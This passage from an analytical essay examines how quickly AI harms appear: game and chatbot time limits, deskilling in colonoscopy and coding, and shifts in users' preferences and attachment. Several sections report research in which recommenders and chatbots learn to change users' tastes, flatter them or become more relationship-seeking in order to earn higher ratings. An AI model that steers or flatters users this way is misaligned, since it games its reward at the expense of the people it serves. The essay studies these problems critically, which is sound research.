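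The researchers looked for a decline in several other ways and found none. Average playtime rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week, and both measures also rose after the 2021 change. Young people may have borrowed adults' accounts, hidden their location or moved to games from small companies that ignored the rule. New installations fell, which is evidence against players opening extra accounts.

The data had no ages, however, and that is a serious weakness for testing a rule that applied only to minors. Tencent, one of China's largest games companies, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of play time on its games in September 2020. Suppose they made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and that the rule stopped every one of them. Heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, a much smaller change than the swings between individual weeks. (Tencent's figure comes from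 after the rule began, so the earlier share may have been higher.)

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that play by adults could have hidden a fall in play by minors, but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. The evidence seems too weak for that conclusion, because it shows that heavy play did not fall across this part of the market, but not whether minors played less. The study also didn't measure health, schoolwork or mood, so it can't show whether playing less would have benefited minors.

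### Limits on companion chatbots

China has taken a milder approach to AI companions. Its rules set no maximum usage time for adults, but providers must remind users to watch the time whenever continuous use passes two hours. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa provides the full text in Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

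Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. For other human-like services, they must provide a minors' mode with optional time limits, but the rules don't specify how many hours. A provider must also carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so the second assessment depends on exposure rather than reported harm.

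The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, so regulators should be able to see whether use falls. The rules don't require providers to test whether users' relationships or moods improve. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules also exclude work assistants and educational services. The two-hour reminder therefore does not apply to many of the tools most likely to cause a loss of skill.

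In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also records the two-hour limit and the later ban.

The transition lasted less than four weeks, which is too short to show what a two-hour limit does over time. If recovery had a half-life of four weeks, a teenager who cut back on the first day would have been only about halfway to the new level when the ban began. The limit was also falling during those weeks, so a later change in a user's mood could reflect the reduced hours, the approaching ban or the loss of a favourite character.

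It is also unclear how many minors the restrictions reached. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks as soon as the company announced them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, describes enforcement as weak and signing up with a false age as easy. It also cites reports of teenagers using the service for up to seven hours a day. A two-hour limit would have greatly cut their use, but they may also have had the strongest reason to evade it.

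Character.AI's records could help answer some of these questions, but the company is now bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Independent researchers may never see those records.

US lawmakers are considering many more restrictions. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She argues that many of them copy ineffective social-media measures, such as age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The gaming study gives her some support on evasion, but it lacks age data, so it is a poor basis for concluding that limits on minors fail.

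### Do break reminders reduce the dose?

A reminder changes a user's dose only if the user acts on it. An earlier draft of China's rules would have required providers to prompt people to take a break after two hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The final version includes only a reminder about the time.

Such reminders also track the length of a session, not total use. Someone who chats for 90 minutes five times a day spends seven and a half hours with the service but may never see one. In the accumulation model, all of those hours count toward harm. In the threshold model, a weekly limit could protect this user where a session reminder would not.

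Companion chatbots can also encourage people to keep talking. Participants interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions ended each turn with another question. One companion told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day that night. The interviews show that this happens, but not how often or how much longer people stay as a result. China's rules forbid providers from prolonging a conversation after a user asks to leave, but this may do little about questions that keep the user from wanting to leave.

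*Safety Nudges* (2026) tests a related idea, messages that warn people about risks while they use a chatbot. It compares a week of ordinary use with a week of warnings, and asks participants whether they used chatbots more, less or about the same in the second week. That design can capture an immediate reaction, but researchers would need a longer trial to learn whether the warnings still work after users have seen dozens of them. They would also need to record total use across chatbots, since a user who closes one may open another.

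## How soon does the loss of skill show?

The examples so far have assumed a latency, but researchers have begun to measure it for lost skill. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video during the examination. Two studies tested whether doctors who have used this software find fewer growths without it. One found a marked fall within three months, and the other found no lasting change.

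### Two studies of colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had almost 28 years of experience.

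*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
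|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| When doctors worked unaided | On AI-off days, between days with AI | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection, experienced doctors | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
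| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something after using the AI. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall of roughly 2 to 5 percentage points would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the two odds ratios about 7 times in 100. This calculation is rough because the studies counted different things, but it suggests that the Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one.

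The Polish result has a serious timing problem. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but for more than a third of patients they did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination.

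The examinations with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, AI usually raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Detection would drop both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if the doctors had begun to search less carefully, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

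The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The Norwegian study is larger, but it was poorly suited to detect a loss for three reasons. First, its experienced doctors did no better with the AI (28.3% before, 26.7% during), so they had little reason to become dependent on it. Second, its measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, although the AI mostly helps doctors find small growths. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so whatever those doctors lost was probably in finding smaller growths, many of which the Norwegian measure would leave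 out. Third, the experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the final phase, so a dip that lasted only a few weeks after the AI was removed would disappear in the average.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less well while they alternate between working with and without the AI, and recover once the AI is gone. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it. They also describe a third study, by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady for three years after the AI arrived and kept improving among the doctors with the highest rates. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this a reassuring signal. But over three years, ordinary learning could offset a loss caused by the AI.

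It is still plausible that skill falls modestly within three months among doctors who come to rely on the AI. These studies provide almost no support for a large fall that persists after the AI is removed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also classes the Polish finding as a signal to investigate, but it overlooks the Norwegian study.

### Why the loss stays hidden while the AI is on

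If the Polish fall was real, the AI would still have passed a rollout gate at those centres. In the three months after its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI and 22.4% of those without, a gain of 2.9 points. This comparison would overstate the AI's benefit because the same doctors did both sets of examinations. If using the AI makes doctors less attentive when they work without it, the control group's results get worse and the AI looks better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the benefits reported in some randomised trials. They could see the drop only because they also had results from before the AI was introduced.

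A hospital that looked only at examinations with the AI would see even less. Suppose a doctor working alone finds a share h of the growths, the AI marks a share a of them, and the two miss growths independently. If the doctor confirms everything the AI marks correctly, together they find

1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

A doctor who finds 75% of growths alone and works with an AI that marks 80% will find 95%. If the doctor's own share then slips to 60%, the joint figure falls only to 92%. The hospital's records would show a rise from 75% to 95% and then a small dip, although the doctor had lost 15 points of skill. In general, if the AI marks a share a of growths, only a fraction 1 − a of the lost skill shows up in the joint result. With an AI that marks 98%, the same 15-point loss would lower the joint figure by 0.3 points, so the loss is harder to see when the AI is better. In practice the dip would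 be even harder to see, because nobody records a growth that both the doctor and the AI missed.

The loss of skill is masked harm, so most of the delay is detection lag, D. If the loss exists by week 6 and nobody works without the AI until it breaks down in week 40, D is at least 34 weeks. A planned test in week 8 could cut D to about two weeks plus the time needed to analyse the scores.

### Experiments that took the AI away

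Several randomised experiments have used such a test. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with neither. One tutor behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had instructions intended to protect learning. Grades during practice were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without a tutor, and 127% higher with the protective one. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The protective version largely avoided this harm.

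A school that judged the ordinary tutor by practice grades would have given it to more students. Asking the students would not have helped much either, because, according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, those who used the AI overestimated how much they had learned.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. According to the trade publication InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. Half of the engineers did the tasks without AI, as a comparison group.

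Anthropic, the AI developer that published the trial, reports that participants with AI help averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as press accounts say. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The quiz covered material that was new to everyone, so it shows that the AI users learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

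Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied the shortest exposures to AI, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In each experiment, one group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning before the last three problems. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

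In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison was unfair to the AI group because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could copy the answers and stay in. Exclusions removed about 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

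The second and largest experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% against the control group's 89%, and skipped 8% against 1%. The evidence that people do worse is therefore fairly consistent across the three experiments, but the evidence that they give up sooner is weaker. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a comparison of such experiments, puts the harm across these trials at about 0.42 standard deviations. That matches the reading experiment, but the largest experiment found a harm of only 0.20, less than half as much.

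People probably don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems unaided, so it had more practice. The AI group may also have been annoyed at losing its helper, and participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A rollout gate does not need to catch an effect that fades overnight.

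The loss of skill seems to depend heavily on how people use the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, whereas those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. According to InfoQ, the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, and those who left the coding to it scored below 40%. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. Bastani and colleagues provide better evidence because they assigned the type of tutor at random.

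AI help can also improve unaided performance. In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when it was removed. A gate based only on the average could therefore pass a system that was helping some users and harming others.

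The best-known study in this area is among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the last session, which bears on lost skill because people who had been writing with ChatGPT then wrote without it. Split evenly, 18 people make two groups of nine, which is enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, and those who came back may not have been typical of the 54. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of skill, since it can fall because someone is learning less or because the task has become easier. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples.

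### What a test without the AI has to include

So the developer can often get some early evidence about the loss of an established skill by taking the AI away for a while. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) proposes periodic sessions with the AI off to keep doctors in practice. These sessions could also serve as tests, and Sánchez suggests evaluating whether audits of unaided competence could be used as a safety indicator.

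Such a test needs either the same people's scores from before they had the AI or the scores of similar people who never had it. It also needs more than one sitting. If scores are low on the first day without the AI but normal by the third, people were probably out of the habit, whereas if they stay low, the loss is more likely to be real. But repeated sittings also give people practice without the AI, which may rebuild the skill that the test is meant to measure. The test also needs enough people to reveal a fall of a few points, which in medicine can mean thousands of examinations.

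Removing the AI will not reveal every kind of dependence. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers still had the skill, but failed to use it when the AI was on and did not mark the cancer. A test for this problem has to leave the AI on and include cases that it gets wrong.

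Testing people's skills early can also warn of harm to others that would take far longer to appear. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional percentage point of adenoma detection goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer. Taken at face value, this means that a lasting six-point fall would raise patients' risk by about a fifth. The number of advanced adenomas in the Polish data held steady, which is a reason to think the true increase would be smaller. Any additional cancers would emerge over the following years, but the hospital could measure the doctors' decline within months.

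### Beginners who never learn the skill

An unaided test is much less useful for people who use the AI from the start of their training, because they have no earlier skill to lose. Suppose trainees normally gain 2 points a month on a test of unaided skill, and trainees with an AI gain 1.5. After one month the gap is half a point, which no realistic test would detect. It grows to 6 points after a year and 18 after three years. The trainees with the AI are still improving, so comparing their scores with their own earlier ones would suggest success. The latency really is long in this case, because most of the harm does not exist until the trainees have missed years of practice.

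Ke and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in a 2026 article on medical education, which Liu and colleagues cite. So far the idea rests more on reasoning than on long studies. The experiments with students and programmers show that people can learn less in a session or a course when the AI does the work. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after coursework with AI. None of these studies followed learners through the years it takes to become competent in a profession. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, adds to the concern about schools, but FutureEd, an education policy centre, notes that it has not yet been peer-reviewed and does not settle how much learning students are losing.

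The limited evidence from trainee doctors is mildly reassuring. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Most of the apparent lasting gain arose because doctors with high detection rates did more of the later examinations. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. This suggests that their skill changed little, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

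These doctors were also not complete beginners, since each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and the study had no comparison group training without the AI, so it can't show whether they would have improved more without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did compare doctors who had trained with and without AI, and reports that those who had trained with it performed better examinations later. But it included only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in ability.

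A convincing study would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without the AI and test both groups unaided throughout their training. This is possible only while some trainees still learn without the AI. A hospital that gives it to every trainee from the first day can compare them only with earlier classes, who had different patients and perhaps different teachers.

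## How soon do preferences, attachments and personal beliefs shift?

Changes in taste and attachment are harder to test for than lost skill. A hospital can test for lost skill by switching the AI off for a day, but there is no correct level of taste or attachment to compare a user with. A user whose tastes have shifted may be content, and the shift may even raise the approval score that the developer relies on. Randomised trials have found small changes in attachment within about four weeks, but most of those trials ended around then.

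### How a score can reward changing the user

Suppose a developer scores a news app by adding up a user's weekly ratings. At first the user rates varied news at 6 and angry commentary at 4. A week of commentary changes the user's taste, and from then on the user rates commentary at 9 and varied news at 3. Over two weeks, varied news earns 6 + 6 = 12 points and commentary earns 4 + 9 = 13. An optimizer that maximises the two-week total will show commentary from the first day, although the user preferred varied news at the start. It can find this sequence by trial and error, without any concept of the user's taste or any intention to change it.

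Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a system that can irreversibly switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, causing the switch becomes the best policy once the planning period is long enough. This is because the reward lost by switching (two points in the first week of the example) is fixed, while the gains keep adding up.

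Scoring the app one week at a time may not fix the problem, even though news wins the first week by 6 to 4. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an optimizer trained only on immediate reward can still end up sacrificing it for later gains. In one test, a program plays a game in which defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers trained it to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

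They then trained many copies side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups, the copies often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more later. Selection rewarded this long-term strategy even though each copy's own training did not. Programs trained with another method, Q-learning, had no selection step but still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

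Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a product and keep the one with the best figures. A staged rollout can work the same way, because only versions that score well pass its gate. So even if a developer trains each version only on immediate ratings, the one that passes could be one that scores well because it changes its users.

Krueger and colleagues also tried this kind of selection on a simulated news recommender, scored on how well it predicted users' clicks. Selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak early version might not reveal the problem. The researchers had built drift into the simulation by making every story increase interest in its topic, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify drift,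 but not that real readers drift this way.

The mix of users in the simulation also changed, because people who disliked what they saw came back less often. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Average satisfaction can therefore rise because users have changed their minds or because dissatisfied users have left. To tell which, a developer has to follow the same people over time.

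In another simulation, reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with one trained only for the next click. The long-term recommender scored higher when judged by the preferences users had at each moment (7.49 versus 5.71), but much lower when judged by the preferences they had started with (−0.08 versus 1.99).

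The researchers chose conditions that would reward steering users, so these figures don't indicate how common the problem is. However, Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have all deployed recommenders that use the same type of training, reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error and can optimize for long-term engagement.

### Costs that arrive after the scoring period

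Suppose that by the third week the commentary has worn the user out and gets only a 2, while varied news would still get a 6. The three-week totals are 15 for commentary and 18 for news. A developer who scores the app over one week or three would choose news, but one who scores it over two weeks would choose commentary.

A longer scoring period can be safer or riskier than a short one. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer period allows more kinds of influence and more time for that influence to be rewarded, but it can also reveal later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but gradually destroys trust, and YouTube explored longer periods partly to avoid it.

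A longer period helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score. If the worn-out user kept watching out of habit, a score based on viewing time would never reflect the harm. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that recommender companies have already moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users stay. They argue that such measures often miss addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse. They see a similar weakness in chatbot training, which relies on people's immediate judgements of single responses. A comforting answer gets a good rating, and that rating doesn't reflect any later loss of resilience.

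These hidden harms can also accumulate. Suppose a developer releases one update a month, and each update raises ratings in its first month but harms users after six months. The developer will have released six updates before the first harm appears. Analysts would then have to work out which update caused it, while the other five updates would be due to harm users over the next five months.

### Which preferences decide whether a shift is a harm?

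At the start of the two-week example, the user prefers news to commentary by 12 points to 8, but after the commentary has changed their preferences, they prefer commentary by 18 to 6. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of settling such disagreements. The table applies six of them to the example, assuming that the user would have read varied news without the app.

| Whose preferences count? | Choice in the example | Main difficulty |
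|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Commentary, 13 to 12 | Can reward changing the user |
| The user's at the end | Commentary, 18 to 12 | Ignores any objections the user had earlier |
| The user's at the start | News, 12 to 8 | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Those the user would have had without the system | News | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| Every version of the user, each of whom must be no worse off | News | May leave the system nothing useful to do |
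| One set that somebody judges to be correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to make that judgement |

Another option is to score only the next step, which has the problems with short periods described above. The eighth option is to maximise satisfaction at each moment but let preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, which may again leave it little to do. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight options either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

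The argument for using the earlier preferences is that the system's influence may have produced the later ones. If a system can talk someone into approving of what it did, that approval is weak evidence that it did the right thing. The final-preference rule is especially vulnerable to this problem, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that common chatbot training resembles that rule, because people judge a response after reading it. This gives the system an incentive to flatter them.

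People often learn from experience, so continuing to serve their initial preferences can also harm them. A therapy chatbot that did this might encourage the habits of thought that a patient would later want to escape. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that kept serving that ambition would make him permanently unhappy.

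We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the change was harmful. If the app had offered chamber music instead of angry commentary, the same ratings would describe someone acquiring a taste, and few people would object. How the change came about seems to matter, for example whether the user knew about it and could have resisted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out people's preferences about how their own preferences should change.

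Denton and colleagues also raise the risk of paternalism, since what people want now may conflict with what someone else thinks is good for them, and ideas of a good life differ between cultures. But some changes are easier to judge. Hardly anyone wants to become lonelier or to feel distress when a chatbot is unavailable, and most people would say so both before and after it happened. Rollout gates could reasonably start with those outcomes.

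A developer can also flag large shifts for review without first deciding whether they are bad. Carroll and colleagues (2022) compare users' preferences with two baselines, the preferences they started with and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Penalising the long-term recommender for departing from these baselines reduced its engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised its score when judged by users' starting preferences from −0.08 to 6.21.

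They also trained a model on records of past use to predict such shifts before release. If this worked, developers would not have to wait for the shifts to appear. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score, judged by users' starting preferences, at 1.28 when it was actually −0.08. Real people are harder to predict than these simulated users, so a developer could use such a model to choose what to monitor but should be wary of treating a good forecast as clearance for release.

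### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more emotionally engaging voice, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day using it.

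The differences between groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, voice users scored an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users at the end of the study. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.03 points higher than those who chose their own topics. On a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, voice users scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower than text users, and people who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who chose their own.

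Even these differences are uncertain. The estimates adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day, but the type of chatbot affected that time. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, while text users averaged 4.4. Comparing people with similar usage in this way can undo the benefit of random assignment, because a text user who uses the chatbot for six minutes a day may differ in other ways from a voice user who does.

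People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial than people who used it less, and they spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so someone having a bad month may have talked to it for longer. Across the whole trial, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

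The trial could also have missed early effects. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, when the average was a low 1.45 out of 5. Any dependence that developed in the first few days would have been included in the baseline.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change in whom people would rather talk to about personal issues. After 28 days of personal conversations with AI, preference for a human had fallen by 10.3% and preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Among people who chose their own topics, preference for a human fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics over the same 28 days, so the season is an unlikely explanation.

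The sample and design match those of the earlier trial, and Fang is an author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. Across the two papers, people who discussed personal topics turned furthest towards AI for support but scored lower on emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics.

Shi and colleagues see the change as the start of a process in which each good experience with AI makes people less likely to turn to each other. That could happen, but the trial measured a stated preference, not whom people confided in. Some participants may just have learned that a chatbot was more useful than they had expected. Denton and colleagues note that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI system can make people more confident when they have it with a person. Whether the new preference is a harm depends on what happens to people's friendships over the following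 months, which a 28-day trial cannot measure.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The most informative trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population to talk to it for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal calculations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later, so the researchers could distinguish the effects of repeated use from those of a single conversation. Nearly 90% of each group completed the study.

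Kirk and colleagues examined whether liking and wanting would diverge, as they can in addiction, when people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They measured liking by asking people how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of attachment was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

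Sadness at parting moved in the opposite direction, rising by about 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with the warmer versions, with a difference of about 1.2 points a week between the warmest and coldest, although the statistical evidence for this difference is only modest (p = 0.045). People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined, which doesn't usually happen as a human friendship deepens.

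The topic of conversation also mattered. The researchers assigned some people to discuss emotional subjects and others to discuss British politics. Those who discussed emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more, for instance by acting on its advice, and felt more comfortable telling it personal things. Both differences grew during the month:

| Difference between groups | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
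| Engagement: warm versions minus cold | 11 points (first session) | 4 points (twentieth session) |
| Reliance: emotional topics minus politics | 7.2 points (week 1) | 10.1 points (week 4) |
| Self-disclosure: emotional topics minus politics | 4.2 points (week 1) | 9.3 points (week 4) |

A rollout gate at the end of the first week would have measured the warm versions' appeal near its peak and the difference in self-disclosure at less than half its later size. The selection effect applies here, because a developer who chose a version by its first-session ratings would have favoured warmth, and most of that advantage was gone within a month.

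People liked the moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The typical 2025 model was slightly warmer than the neutral version in the trial. We would expect this trend if developers select for immediate approval, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a company might make a chatbot friendlier for other reasons.

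Extending these trends far beyond four weeks would be a mistake. At 1.9 points a week, sadness at parting would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. The increase also came mainly from the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to that prospect. If so, a longer trial would have found the same jump at its own end and little change before it. Reports of users distressed by outages and changes to companion apps also suggest that attachment may show most clearly when the service is interrupted.

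Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, though participants became more inclined to seek AI companionship. This is evidence against claims that a daily chat makes the average person feel better, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for people who are especially lonely, or an effect that takes months. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial, so AI may already have had some of its effects on them.

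Longer studies are scarce. In their survey of the field, *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe five such trials, the longest lasting 12 weeks. They explain that participants drop out over time, and that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users. Having participants talk to the AI on a fixed schedule also leaves little room for a feedback loop between harm and use.

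### Flattery and changed beliefs

One trial in that survey deals with sycophantic AI, which flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Ibrahim and others followed people for three weeks to learn how continued use affected their view of their relationships. Denton and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that human relationships can start to feel more effortful and less satisfying. Neither overview reports the size of the effect, so its importance is hard to judge, but the trial suggests that such a change can appear within weeks.

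A developer could easily miss such a change. Someone who finds friends more tiresome than before may rate the chatbot more highly by comparison, so the harm would look like satisfaction with the product. To detect it, researchers have to ask about the user's other relationships, which an ordinary product survey would not normally cover.

Beliefs can change much faster. A single conversation may persuade someone, and a researcher can measure the effect minutes later, so latency is close to zero. It is harder to tell how long the new belief lasts, and direct evidence on this is limited. Kirk and colleagues found that people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious had shifted after four weeks of use, but most participants were still talking to the chatbot every weekday at that point. Mitchell and colleagues observe that research on manipulation has focused on what is visible within one session,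 and that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect.

A shift in belief that fades quickly after one conversation can persist in someone who keeps having similar conversations. Suppose a conversation moves a person's opinion by 8 points, and half of any remaining shift fades each week. Four weeks after a single conversation, only half a point is left, and researchers would probably miss it in a follow-up survey. But if the person has a similar conversation every week, the shift builds up until it ranges from 8 points just before each conversation to 16 just after. The discussion of personal doses applies the same recovery model to a lost skill. To tell whether such a shift is temporary, researchers would have to test regular users again some weeks after they had stopped.

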